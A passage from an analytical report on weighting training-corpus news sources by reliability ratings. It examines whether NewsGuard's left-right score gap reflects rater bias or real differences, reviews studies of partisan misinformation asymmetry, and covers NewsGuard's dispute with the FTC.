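1. **Calculate the token-weighted gap.** This is $G_u$ with $u_i = n_i$, the number of tokens from source $i$. If the lean labels have several steps, the average score at each step will show whether the relationship is a slope or an arch.
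2. **Calculate the change in shares.** For the left-leaning sources $L$, the change is

$$\Delta_L = \frac{\sum_{i \in L} w_i n_i}{\sum_j w_j n_j} - \frac{\sum_{i \in L} n_i}{\sum_j n_j}$$

where $j$ runs over all news sources and $w_i$ is the sampling weight. The same calculation for right-leaning, centrist and unlabelled sources shows where the text went. A fall in the right's share could benefit the centre more than the left.

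3. **Repeat both without the ten largest outlets.** In a concentrated corpus, a few newspapers can determine the result.

In the invented example with two newspapers and forty blogs, proportional weights raise the left share from 48 to 53 percent. Removing the two newspapers widens the token-weighted gap from 14 to 30 points, and the weights then raise the left share from 25 to 45 percent. These later figures describe the small sites, whose pattern is almost completely hidden in the figures for the full corpus.

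When the two versions differ this much, the largest outlets' scores and lean labels are worth checking by hand, since one wrong label could change the result. Repeating the calculation with a second measure of lean also helps, as does reading a random sample of articles from each side to estimate how much of the text is political.

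## Testing the ratings for political bias

The score gap between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets can come from differences in the outlets' reliability, bias among the raters, or both. A simple model shows why collecting more ratings of the same kind cannot distinguish these causes, and what other evidence could.

### What a score gap can and cannot reveal

Suppose a rater gives outlet $i$ the score

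$$s_i = q_i + \beta\,\ell_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the outlet's true reliability and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. The outlet's lean, $\ell_i$, is ½ if it is left-leaning, −½ if it is right-leaning and 0 if it is in the centre, so $\beta$ is the rater bias in points. If $\beta$ is 10, a left-leaning outlet scores 10 points more than an equally reliable right-leaning one.

Over many outlets the random errors average out, and the score gap becomes

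$$G = (\bar q_L - \bar q_R) + \beta$$

where $\bar q_L$ and $\bar q_R$ are the average true reliabilities of the two sides. Rating another thousand outlets would make $G$ more precise, but there would still be one equation with two unknowns.

If two raters score the same outlets on the same scale, subtracting one rater's gap from the other's removes the true reliabilities and leaves $\beta_1 - \beta_2$. This difference shows which rater favours the left more, but not how biased either one is. For example, it is zero if both have a bias of 10 points.

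A shared bias can even make raters agree more. Suppose half the outlets lean each way, lean is unrelated to true reliability, and two raters have the same bias but independent random errors. Their scores then correlate at

$$r = \frac{\sigma_q^2 + \beta^2/4}{\sigma_q^2 + \beta^2/4 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ are the standard deviations of true reliability and of random error. If these are 20 and 10 points, two unbiased raters correlate at 0.80. If both have a 30-point bias, the correlation rises to 0.86.

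Lin and colleagues suggest that wide agreement among raters may reflect real differences between outlets, though they concede that their combined score would keep any bias the raters share. The agreement is good evidence that the ratings don't reflect one rater's whims, but weak evidence against a shared bias. Raters also influence one another, since Media Bias/Fact Check's score counts other organisations' fact checks. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) found that both experts and ordinary users often take a site's politics into account when they judge its reliability. NewsGuard's criteria leave out political alignment, so its analysts could only be doing this informally, and the finding doesn't show which side would benefit.

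### Which sites get rated

A skewed choice of sites can produce a misleading gap between left and right. If a company's staff looked for bad right-wing sites and ignored similar left-wing ones, the gap in average scores would widen even if every score were fair.

Lühring's team searched by hand for busy sites missing from NewsGuard's ratings and found almost none. According to the Complexity Science Hub, the team also found that the missing sites did not lean systematically towards any ideology. NewsGuard says it covers the publishers behind more than 95 percent of online engagement with news.

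This is fairly convincing for sites that people visit, but less so for the small sites that NewsGuard's staff add at their own discretion. The database grew by about 137 domains a month between 2019 and 2024, and the staff's choices about which sites to add could partly explain the 34-point gap in the full database.

The choice of which sites to rate matters less for weighting training data than for comparing the average scores of left- and right-leaning sites. A fair score for a site in the corpus stays fair whatever other sites are rated. A skewed choice does harm through the weights given to unrated sites, and through any model trained on the rated sites to predict scores for the rest.

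### Criteria that leave little to judgement

Some of NewsGuard's criteria, such as whether a site names its owner, leave little room for an analyst's politics to affect the rating. If right-leaning sites fail these criteria more often, their practices really do differ from those of other sites. If the whole score gap came from such criteria, uneven judgement could not explain it.

The four transparency criteria (ownership, advertising labels, who is in charge and writers' names) are worth 25 points together, so they can explain at most 25 points of the 34-point gap between left-leaning and right-leaning sites. At least 9 points must come from the five criteria that require more judgement. Transparency alone could in principle explain the 25-point gap on AllSides' list of better-known outlets, but only if every left-leaning outlet passed all four criteria and every right-leaning outlet failed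 all four, which seems very unlikely.

The published gaps use total scores, so they do not show how much comes from the transparency criteria and how much from the judgement calls. A subscriber could easily calculate this, because NewsGuard supplies the result for each criterion. A large gap on the transparency criteria would support Lühring's view that small partisan sites score badly partly because they lack basic disclosures. A gap concentrated in the judgement calls would be harder to interpret, because it would fit biased analysts and a real difference in accuracy equally well.

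Even the simple criteria need some recoding before this test. The Washington Free Beacon, for example, disclosed its ownership but lost the points because of where it put the disclosure. It would be better to record only whether the information appears anywhere on the site.

The nine criteria are also not fully independent. Lühring and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of measurements that rise and fall together. The criteria on false content and deceptive headlines correlated at 0.9 and belonged to a single factor that accounted for 58 percent of the variation. Sites that publish falsehoods may also write misleading headlines, or an analyst who has decided that a site is bad may mark it down on both. Either way, the 32 points assigned to these two criteria are usually won or lost together, so an unfair judgement about one is likely to lower a site's score substantially.

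### Matched pairs of outlets

Comparing similar outlets on opposite political sides is the natural way to hold $q_i$ constant. NewsGuard (2026) offered three such pairs in a January 2026 petition, and the conservative outlet has the higher score in each. Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the Washington Examiner higher than the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller higher than Daily Kos.

These pairs refute the claim that NewsGuard always rates left-leaning outlets higher. They are weak evidence of its average bias, though, because NewsGuard picked them to make its case. Lin and colleagues' combined expert score, which excludes NewsGuard's ratings, also places the Daily Caller (0.47) above Daily Kos (0.41), but it places MSNBC (0.59) above Fox News (0.53). The combined score uses ratings from 2022, while NewsGuard's pairs are from a different date.

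A fair test would pair left- and right-leaning outlets by size, age, format and amount of original reporting before anyone looked at their scores. It would also need far more than three pairs. If the score difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 25 points for reasons unrelated to politics, the average over three pairs has a standard error of about 14 points. With 100 pairs, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, and the test could just detect a bias of 5 points.

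Reliability itself is the hardest trait to match. Two magazines of the same size and age can differ greatly in accuracy, so a gap between their ratings could still reflect accuracy, political bias in the ratings, or both. Matching on failed fact checks would help only if the fact-checkers were unbiased, which is part of what critics dispute.

### A second panel with different politics

The best-known outside comparison is between professional fact-checkers and a balanced lay panel, a group of ordinary people whose ratings are weighted so that each party counts equally. For *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019), Pennycook and Rand surveyed 1,010 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 970 through the survey company Lucid. Participants rated their trust in 60 sources, which the researchers had sorted into mainstream outlets,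 hyperpartisan sites such as Breitbart and Daily Kos, and sites that publish blatant falsehoods. The researchers also got ratings from eight professionals recruited through the Poynter Institute's international fact-checking network, according to CJR's *New study finds trust in traditional media (mostly) transcends partisanship* (2019).

When Democrats and Republicans were weighted equally, the public's ratings correlated with the fact-checkers' at 0.90. Every mainstream outlet outscored every hyperpartisan and fake-news site, with one exception involving Salon in the first survey. MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* gives average trust by party in one of the surveys, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column is the average of the two parties.

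| Sources | Democrats | Republicans | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Hyperpartisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fake-news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Republicans distrusted the worst sites about as much as Democrats did, including conservative ones. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, Republicans gave CNN 0.34 and Breitbart 0.27. This is evidence against the idea that experts rate such sites low only because of their politics.

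The correlation of 0.90 between the balanced panel's ratings and the fact-checkers' is much less reassuring about the better-known outlets. The researchers wrote that the agreement came largely from the very low ratings both groups gave to hyperpartisan and fake-news sites, as quoted in Nieman Lab's *Individually, people aren't great at judging news sources* (2019). The two groups disagreed far more about mainstream outlets. The balanced panel put Fox News slightly above the average mainstream outlet, whereas the fact-checkers gave it 0.48, compared with 0.73 for USA Today and 1.00 for the New York Times. A curator setting weights for large conservative outlets cannot use the correlation to decide which group is right.

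The correlation also leaves surprising room for bias. Suppose the lay panel measured true reliability perfectly, and the fact-checkers' ratings differed from it only by a bias against the right. If lean is unrelated to reliability, as before, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \beta^2/4}}$$

This equals 0.90 when $\beta$ is about 0.97 times $\sigma_q$. If true reliability has a standard deviation of 20 points, a bias of 19 points is compatible with the result. Comparing the two panels' score gaps for the same outlets would test for bias more directly than correlating their ratings.

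In *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020) repeated the survey with 984 people and 89 sites. They told half the participants that Facebook would use the results to decide which sites to show more often. This made the parties' ratings slightly more polarised, but the effects on the two sides roughly cancelled out. The balanced ratings correlated with the fact-checkers' at 0.87 among participants who weren't told about Facebook and 0.88 among those who were.

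Democrats' ratings correlated with the fact-checkers' at 0.88 to 0.89, and Republicans' at 0.69 to 0.73. Epstein and colleagues conclude that Republicans are less discerning, mainly because they distrust reliable mainstream outlets. That conclusion takes the fact-checkers as the standard, but Democrats would also agree with them more if the fact-checkers leaned left. Pennycook and Rand argue that the party difference isn't only a matter of people trusting outlets that share their politics, but correlations with fact-checkers' ratings can't show whether the fact-checkers are biased. It is harder to explain by fact-checker bias why Republicans alone still ranked the sites in broadly the same order as the fact-checkers.

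Familiarity also complicates the test, because participants recognised only about 30 percent of the sites and overwhelmingly distrusted the rest. In the second study, mainstream sites scored 0.74 points higher than the others, but controlling for whether participants recognised the sites reduced the gap to 0.34 points. Much of the apparent skill at spotting hoax sites may therefore be distrust of unfamiliar names, which would also lower the ratings of excellent small newspapers.

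The ratings get worse when they come only from people who know a site. Republicans scored the hyperpartisan sites they recognised at 0.45 and the mainstream ones at 0.40. As Rand told MIT News, most people familiar with fake-news outlets like them.

In Lin and colleagues' data, Ad Fontes Media's politically mixed panels of analysts gave Newsmax 0.49, while the fact-checkers gave it 0.14. Part of that difference reflects the fact-checkers' harsher scale, so a curator should convert both sets of scores to ranks before comparing how the two groups rate left- and right-leaning outlets.

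### Blind checks of sampled articles

The most direct test would measure $q_i$ without relying on an outlet's reputation. A research team would draw random articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, remove the publishers' names and have people with a range of political views check the factual claims. The share of false articles on each side would estimate the real difference, and the team could then check whether the raters had given similar scores to outlets with similar error rates.

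Epstein and colleagues similarly proposed solving the familiarity problem by having people rate individual articles without knowing the source, then averaging the ratings by site.

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* comes close to this design, though it tested whether the public could help platforms find misinformation. The researchers started with 796 links from Facebook, dropped those that no longer worked or had no factual claim in the headline or opening, and randomly chose 207 of the remaining 463. Professional fact-checkers rated all 207, and each lay participant rated 20. Facebook had deliberately included more articles that were going viral or that its software suspected of being false, so the sample cannot give fair error rates for outlets.

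If 5 percent of one side's articles contained a serious falsehood and 10 percent of the other's did, a team testing outlets would need about 430 articles from each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 significance level. Blinding would be imperfect, because a distinctive style can reveal the publisher and searching for evidence often turns up the original article. Checkers could still disagree along party lines about what counts as misleading, but the team could measure and report that disagreement, which is impossible with a single published score.

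AllSides runs blind surveys with people from across the political spectrum, but it asks them about lean rather than reliability. Similar surveys with a fact-checking stage would be more useful for testing whether reliability ratings are politically biased.

### The critics' charges and the replies

The Media Research Center's main argument for bias is the gap between NewsGuard's scores for left- and right-leaning outlets. Its first comparison, quoted in ConWebWatch's *The MRC's Loud And Lame War On NewsGuard*, included strongly left-wing magazines such as Jacobin and The Nation in the high-scoring left group. This weakens the reply that NewsGuard just penalises outlets far from the centre, but it doesn't show whether the gap comes from bias or from a real difference in reliability.

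The Center has a better argument about USA Today, which kept a perfect score of 100 points after it emerged that one of its reporters had fabricated sources. The score can be defended under NewsGuard's rules, because the criterion on false content requires a significant level of it and another criterion rewards corrections. Testing for bias would require a matched pair, to see whether a conservative newspaper in the same position would also keep its 100 points.

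Lühring says bias seems unlikely because the American media system is "flooded with right-wing sources" that tend not to follow professional editorial practices. She and her co-authors also cite studies in which misinformation circulates mostly on the right, and the ratings' agreement with those of other experts. The Complexity Science Hub went further, announcing in a headline that the study found no bias. The audit gives good evidence about coverage and stability, but it did not measure outlets' accuracy independently, and the auditors acknowledge in their own slides that they cannot validate the ratings. The ratings agree with those of other experts, but all of them could share a bias.

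Critics also point to the politics of NewsGuard's executives and advisers. The Washington Free Beacon counted 20 who gave to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, and six who gave to Republicans. It also reported that co-founder Steven Brill suggested in 2020 that the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a hoax. According to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP, Newsmax's spokesman called Brill a Democratic activist and donor who started NewsGuard to deprive conservative media of advertising. Brill replied that he has never donated to a politician and that his only political work was as a student, for John Lindsay, a Republican mayor of New York. His co-founder, Gordon Crovitz, is a former publisher of the Wall Street Journal.

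The staff's politics make a non-zero $\beta$ more plausible but don't show how large it is. They matter more on criteria that involve judgement, which is the Free Beacon's strongest point. The criterion worth the most points depends on whether readers risk being seriously misled on "important topics", a phrase that NewsGuard does not clearly define. NewsGuard held against Newsmax an interview in which a safety consultant concluded from video that a woman fatally shot by an immigration agent in Minneapolis had been driving towards the agent. Analyses by the Washington Post and the New York Times contradicted this. NewsGuard's chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, said that the word "significant" mainly separates such claims from minor errors like a misspelled name. A conservative reader may still object to treating the findings of two newspapers that conservatives distrust as the standard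 of truth.

Most of the gap between China Daily's 44.5 points and Newsmax's 20 comes from the criterion on false content, which China Daily passes and Newsmax fails. Without the 22 points for passing it, China Daily would have 22.5. The points table also implies that both sites failed the 18-point criterion on responsible reporting, because no combination that includes those 18 points adds up to either score. If Newsmax passed the criterion on false content, its score would rise to 42. If that also led NewsGuard to pass it on responsible reporting, it would have exactly 60 and count as reliable.

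Skibinski called the comparison cherry-picked, since Fox News, the New York Post and many other conservative outlets score well above China Daily. He said NewsGuard counts a claim as false only when clear evidence contradicts it. He conceded that China's control over information may hide some falsehoods, and said the alternative would be guessing. The critics have found a flaw, because a state that suppresses evidence can raise its own media's scores. But this bias is between countries, and it doesn't show how NewsGuard treats the American left and right.

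A curator should handle state-run media separately. A minimum score of 60 would exclude both China Daily and Newsmax, but weighting sites in proportion to their scores would give China Daily 2.2 times Newsmax's weight, and cubing the scores first would raise that to 11 times.

The Free Beacon also found a mistake in NewsGuard's entry on it. NewsGuard had accused it of falsely reporting that a voter-registration group was working with a medical-records company, although the group's parent organisation had described the partnership on its website. Skibinski removed the passage without admitting an error and said it had never affected the score. One mistake could be random error, but checking a random sample of NewsGuard's written reports and counting the mistakes against each political side would show whether the mistakes favour one.

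### The dispute with the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer-protection law, entered the dispute in May 2025. It sent NewsGuard a 21-page demand for records going back to the company's founding in 2018, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026). The agency said it was investigating whether advertising boycotts broke antitrust law.

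In September 2025 the FTC approved a merger between two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, on the condition that Omnicom no longer withhold advertising from publishers because of their political views unless an individual client tells it to (FTC, 2025). The order also bars the merged company from using services that rate news sites' journalistic standards, and NewsGuard says it has lost business as a result.

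NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, accusing it of punishing the company for its opinions. On April 17 the FTC withdrew its demand, after NewsGuard had handed over more than 40,000 pages. The trial court denied an injunction against the investigation, and NewsGuard appealed to the D.C. Circuit (MLex, *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe*, 2026). At the hearing on October 6, the judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the FTC had caused (Perlman, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*, 2026). The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

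A ruling would not settle whether the ratings are biased, because NewsGuard could win or lose regardless of their accuracy. When the FTC rejected NewsGuard's earlier petition, it said a retaliation claim requires protected speech, an official action serious enough to deter an ordinary speaker, and a causal link between them. It did not list accurate ratings as a requirement. In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) quotes the Supreme Court to argue that it is not the government's job to correct the balance of private expression, and Brill told the Associated Press that his company has a constitutional right to be biased.

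## Testing for a partisan asymmetry in misinformation without expert raters

If professional raters all share a bias, collecting more of their ratings cannot reveal it. Researchers have therefore used politically balanced groups of non-experts as judges, mostly in studies of social media. If rater bias explained the entire score gap, the difference between left and right should disappear when these groups do the judging. In most of the studies it does not. But nearly all of them measure what people share or believe, not what outlets publish, which is what a training corpus contains.

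### Notes that both sides accept

Users of X (formerly Twitter) who volunteer for its Community Notes programme write short corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, a rule researchers call bridging.

The software learns who usually disagrees from the ratings alone. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the basic model. It predicts the rating that person $u$ gives note $n$, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful", as

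$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the same for all ratings, $i_u$ reflects how generous the rater is, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note seems regardless of the rater's viewpoint. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a roughly left-to-right political scale, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note needs an $i_n$ of at least 0.40 to count as helpful.

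Suppose $\mu$ is 0.5, everyone is equally generous ($i_u = 0$), and left-wing raters sit at −1 and right-wing raters at 1. If everyone on the left rates a note helpful and everyone on the right rates it unhelpful, the model fits those ratings with $f_n = -0.5$ and $i_n = 0$, and the note fails. If both sides rate it helpful, $f_n = 0$ and $i_n = 0.5$, and it passes. The note with only left-wing support would still fail if left-wing raters outnumbered the others nine to one, because viewpoint explains every rating. (The real software also shrinks these numbers somewhat, so that it doesn't read too much into a few ratings.)

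In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) used this system to compare the parties. They analyzed 218,382 notes that volunteers had proposed on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024. They used two methods to infer each poster's party from the accounts the poster followed, and had a language model read the poster's recent tweets when the methods disagreed.

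| | Posts by Democrats | Posts by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 40% | 60% |
| Proposed notes that passed | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| Number of notes that passed | 5,911 | 13,658 |

The last row gives the main result, a ratio of 2.3 to 1, which is the product of two smaller ratios. Republicans' posts attracted 1.50 times as many proposed notes, and those notes were 1.54 times as likely to pass. When only one of the two methods for inferring party was used, the overall ratio was 1.7 or 2.1, depending on the method.

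The number of proposed notes alone is a poor measure of misinformation, because people propose notes on posts they merely dislike. For example, volunteers proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's tweets, but only 13 passed.

Posting volume does not seem to explain why Republicans get more notes. In a random sample of 474,394 English tweets, Renault and colleagues found that Democrats still posted more than Republicans, although the gap had narrowed since Elon Musk bought the platform. But they counted posts rather than views, and volunteers tend to write notes on posts from large accounts. If Republicans' posts reach more people, they could attract more notes without being any less accurate.

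The other worry is that Democrats may write most of the notes. Writers do favour their own side. Andreou and Sirivianos found a correlation of 0.54 between writers' positions on the political spectrum and those of their notes. But if a surplus of Democratic writers were stretching to find fault with Republicans, notes on Republicans' posts should fail more often. Those notes passed more often, and their odds of passing were still 63 percent higher after Renault and colleagues adjusted for topic and for the poster's follower count, verification and number of tweets. I find this the most persuasive part of the study, because neither a surplus of Republican posts nor a surplus of Democratic writers easily explains it. Better writing or sourcing in the notes on Republicans' posts could still explain it.

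Community Notes relies partly on professional fact-checkers. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) found links to fact-checkers in 7 percent of helpful English notes and 1 percent of unhelpful ones. But a note that cites a fact-checker still has to satisfy right-wing raters too, so fact-checkers supply some of the evidence without deciding which notes are rated helpful.

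The algorithm also balances only left against right. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it to 213 million ratings, they found a second line of disagreement, largely separate from politics, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5 percent of those that also caused little disagreement on this second line, but only 11.7 percent of those that caused the most. These figures count against the possibility that notes pass because people on both sides who trust health agencies and large newspapers outnumber those who don't.

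The partisan difference varies a lot by topic. Among posts with helpful notes, Republicans wrote 82 percent of those about health, 73 percent of those about politics, 69 percent of those about science and 64 percent of those about the economy. That is a ratio of 4.5 to 1 for health and 1.8 to 1 for the economy.

These figures are not error rates, because Community Notes flags only a small, unusual selection of false posts and has no matching count of true ones. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify in early 2026. Only 3.3 percent of them carried a displayed note, although Grok rated about half false when it gave a clear verdict. X's rules also prohibit displaying notes that confirm a post is accurate.

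### Suspended accounts and neutral rules

Outlet ratings from ordinary people give another way to compare the parties. *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study in *Nature* by a team that included Pennycook and Rand. The team sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half supporting Trump and half Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

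To see whether the groups had behaved differently, the team looked at the links they had shared to 60 news sites in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers and balanced panels of laypeople rated the sites, as in Pennycook and Rand's 2019 study. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality outlets.

A rule that ignores politics can produce suspension rates like these. Suppose Twitter suspends 40 percent of users who often share misinformation and 2 percent of everyone else, whatever their party. If 46 percent of the Trump group and 7 percent of the Biden group are frequent sharers (invented figures), the suspension rates are about 19 and 5 percent. A reliability floor works the same way.

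The team acknowledges that unequal suspensions don't prove whether Twitter was biased or fair, since either kind of rule could produce the same figures. Rand also warned that politically active Twitter users do not represent Americans in general and that the data come from one period.

The team found similar links between conservatism and sharing low-quality news in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, which cover 16 countries and the years 2016 to 2023. The links appeared with both expert and lay ratings, and they make the finding less dependent on one election. However, lay raters distrust unfamiliar sites, so some of the difference may reflect conservatives sharing more obscure sources rather than less accurate ones.

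### Which true and false stories spread

Garrett and Bond (2021), in *Conservatives' susceptibility to political misperceptions*, started from news stories rather than from the people who share content, as both studies so far do. Every two weeks for six months in 2019, they picked 20 of the news stories with the most engagement on Facebook and Twitter, ten whose main claim was clearly true and ten whose main claim was clearly false. They then had five Democrats and five Republicans judge which party each of the 240 resulting statements would help.

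| Which side the statement helps | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 65% | 23% |
| Right | 10% | 46% |
| Neither | 25% | 31% |

These percentages do not show how often stories that help the right are false, because the team deliberately chose equal numbers of true and false stories. To estimate that, we need the share of all viral political stories that are false, $\pi$. Then

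$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{helps right}) = \frac{0.46\,\pi}{0.46\,\pi + 0.10\,(1-\pi)}$$

If I assume that 10 percent of viral political stories are false, this gives 34 percent. The same calculation for stories that help the left gives 4 percent. The method also assumes that the chosen stories are typical of viral true and false ones.

The difference is large, but it is hard to apply to outlets because a story that helps the left need not come from a left-leaning publisher. Ohio State University's *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021) gives the example of a government report on overcrowded migrant facilities in Texas, which a conservative paper could also have covered accurately. A Republican was president in 2019, so accurate criticism of the government tended to help Democrats. Garrett and Bond leave open how much the pattern depends on who is in power. The study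 also relies on professional judgement, since the team used fact-checks, other news coverage and the source's domain to decide which stories were true.

In *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, Clemm von Hohenberg (2023) came closer to sampling news as outlets publish it. He collected 775,282 items from American sources on Google News between October 2019 and May 2020, and 710 items that three fact-checking sites had reviewed. He then randomly drew 40 items from each collection, replacing any that were opinion pieces, nonpolitical or otherwise unsuitable.

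He checked the items from Google News and found that all 40 were true. Of the 40 from the fact-checkers, 31 were false. A politically balanced group of raters judged the false items more favourable to conservative beliefs than the true ones, by 0.52 points on a scale from −2 to 2. This agrees with Garrett and Bond, but fact-checkers had selected every false item.

### Where the difference shrinks or reverses

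Clemm von Hohenberg also asked 1,393 Americans how accurate the items were. Liberals were better than conservatives at telling true from false, but also more inclined to believe claims that suited their politics. When he balanced the true and false items by political slant, both differences tended to disappear. The apparent difference in judgement may therefore come largely from the claims people encounter.

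The gap also looks smaller in a study of which posts get notes. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 98,685 posts on which at least five X users had requested a note, nearly all after the period that Renault and colleagues covered. Where the team could estimate the author's politics, the posts were split almost evenly between the parties. Posts from right-leaning authors had only about 11 percent higher odds of getting a note than posts from left-leaning ones. However, that estimate adjusts for how misleading a language model judged each post to be, and for how often the public figures the author followed had made false statements. If Republicans' posts attract notes because they are more misleading, those adjustments remove much of the difference. The study also counted notes that never passed.

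Some findings concern how extreme people's views are more than which side they are on. In *Author Correction*, Mosleh and Rand (2022) withdrew a sentence from the abstract of their earlier paper, *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*. The sentence said that more extreme views went with more exposure to misinformation among conservatives but not among liberals. The paper itself makes the weaker claim that the link is stronger among conservatives. It also relies on the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Another team's paper, *Misinformation is a problem for political extremes, more so for conservatives*, reports that liberals who see hardline liberal content also see more misinformation. A curator should therefore expect unreliable outlets on the far left as well as on the right.

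The asymmetry reverses on at least one subject. RealClearPolling's *Social Media Meets the Flat Earth Society* reports a YouGov poll in which 42 percent of Democrats and 7 percent of Republicans said that the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, was faked. A third of Democrats also doubted that a later attack at the White House Correspondents' Association dinner was real. These false beliefs are politically convenient for Democrats, but the poll doesn't measure how many outlets published them.

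In the mathematical model of *How media competition fuels the spread of misinformation*, the side that starts out less popular is more likely to resort to misinformation. If real media behave this way, the partisan asymmetry could also change as the parties gain or lose popularity. Lasser and colleagues found that, by expert ratings, the gap in reliability between the links shared by Republicans and Democrats in Congress has already widened.

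More recent data from X still show a difference. *@Grok Is This True?* covers about 1.7 million requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Both were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. This is weak evidence of an asymmetry because the political balance of the text the chatbots learned from is itself in question, and because they agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time. Newer Community Notes data will also be harder to interpret because AI writers supplied about 18 percent of helpful notes by early January 2026, according to the news site Indicator.

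### Who chooses the topics and claims

A politically balanced group of raters can still produce a biased result if other people choose which claims it rates. Those people may scrutinise Republicans more, or pick subjects on which Republicans are more often wrong. Science 2.0, a science blog, makes this objection to research on Community Notes, arguing that Republicans may only be "caught" more often. It also complains that some of the claims are trivial, such as a rumour about the release of a video game.

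The objection has some support. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) concludes from earlier research that both professional and volunteer fact-checkers show partisan asymmetries in what they choose to check. The choice of headlines can also affect whether a study finds a partisan difference. Clemm von Hohenberg reanalysed an experiment in which people judged 24 headlines. He drew 16 of the 24 headlines 500 times, keeping the same balance of true and false and of left and right. Democrats were significantly better at telling true from false in only 49 percent of the draws.

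Each study deals with part of the problem. In Renault and colleagues' data, extra scrutiny could explain why Republicans' posts attract more proposed notes, but it should lower the share that pass. Changing the mix of their five broad topics cannot remove the difference either, because Republicans wrote at least 64 percent of the posts with helpful notes in every topic. Narrower subjects within those topics could still show the reverse, as the Butler poll suggests. In the 2025 chatbot data, Republicans as well as Democrats were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans.

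Garrett and Bond let public engagement determine the pool of stories, which limited their own influence but didn't remove it. They still had to pick 20 stories from about 5,000 and decide which claims were clear enough to use. The platforms' algorithms also affected which stories got engagement.

Researchers can avoid using existing claims by inventing their own. Northwestern University describes a survey during and after the 2020 election that used pairs of made-up falsehoods, some critical of Democrats and others of Republicans. This works well for comparing how readily each side believes falsehoods, but it can't show which falsehoods outlets publish. Researchers can also let participants supply the claims. In *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024), the claims that people believed most readily came from other participants, not the initial list, which drew on fact-checkers' work. Fact-checkers'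 lists can evidently miss claims that matter to people.

### From shared posts to published pages

A curator needs to know how often left-leaning and right-leaning outlets publish false material. Sharing data can answer this only under an extra assumption. Suppose a share $f$ of one side's articles is false, and a false article gets $m$ times as many shares as a true one. If $s$ is the false share of all the links people share from that side, then

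$$\frac{s}{1-s} = m\,\frac{f}{1-f}$$

The ratio of these odds between the two sides is the same for shared links as for published articles only if $m$ is the same on both sides. If 2 percent of each side's articles are false, but right-wing readers share false articles four times as often as true ones while left-wing readers share both equally, 7.5 percent of the right's shared links will be false and 2 percent of the left's, even though the outlets are equally accurate.

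There is reason to expect some of the asymmetry to carry over to a training corpus, since publishers earn money from stories that people share. Garrett and Bond cannot rule out that conservative outlets produce misleading stories because their readers want them. The study of suspended accounts also counted links to news sites, which politically balanced panels of laypeople rated. Its data are therefore closer to a training corpus than data from Community Notes, which mostly concern what users write themselves. Renault and colleagues point out that posts with links make up only a small fraction of social media content.

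For recent American political news, the evidence from balanced judges makes it likely that at least part of the score gap is a real difference in reliability. If so, rater bias may explain some of the gap but not all of it. The 2.3-to-1 ratio cannot be converted into rating points, so it does not show how much of a 25-point gap is real.

The evidence is even weaker for a particular outlet or for its whole archive. Falsehoods are easiest to find in viral political claims, so the two sides' complete archives probably differ less than their most popular political stories do. The difference will also depend on subject, and may be larger in a corpus with a lot of health news than in one with mostly business news.

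Clemm von Hohenberg's 40 items from Google News are the only random sample of published news in these studies, but the curator can't answer her question with them. Google selects sources it considers authoritative, and he did not compare left-leaning outlets with right-leaning ones. He found no false items among the 40, but even for the outlets on Google News, that is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7 percent at 95 percent confidence.

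A blind check of political articles drawn at random from the corpus could answer that question, but it takes a lot of work if serious falsehoods are rare. Distinguishing a 1 percent rate of serious falsehoods from a 2 percent rate requires about 2,300 articles from each side, over five times as many as distinguishing 5 percent from 10 percent. It makes sense to start with the outlets that the planned weights or floor affect most, because mistakes in their ratings would change the corpus most.

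## Correcting for lean, and what each correction costs

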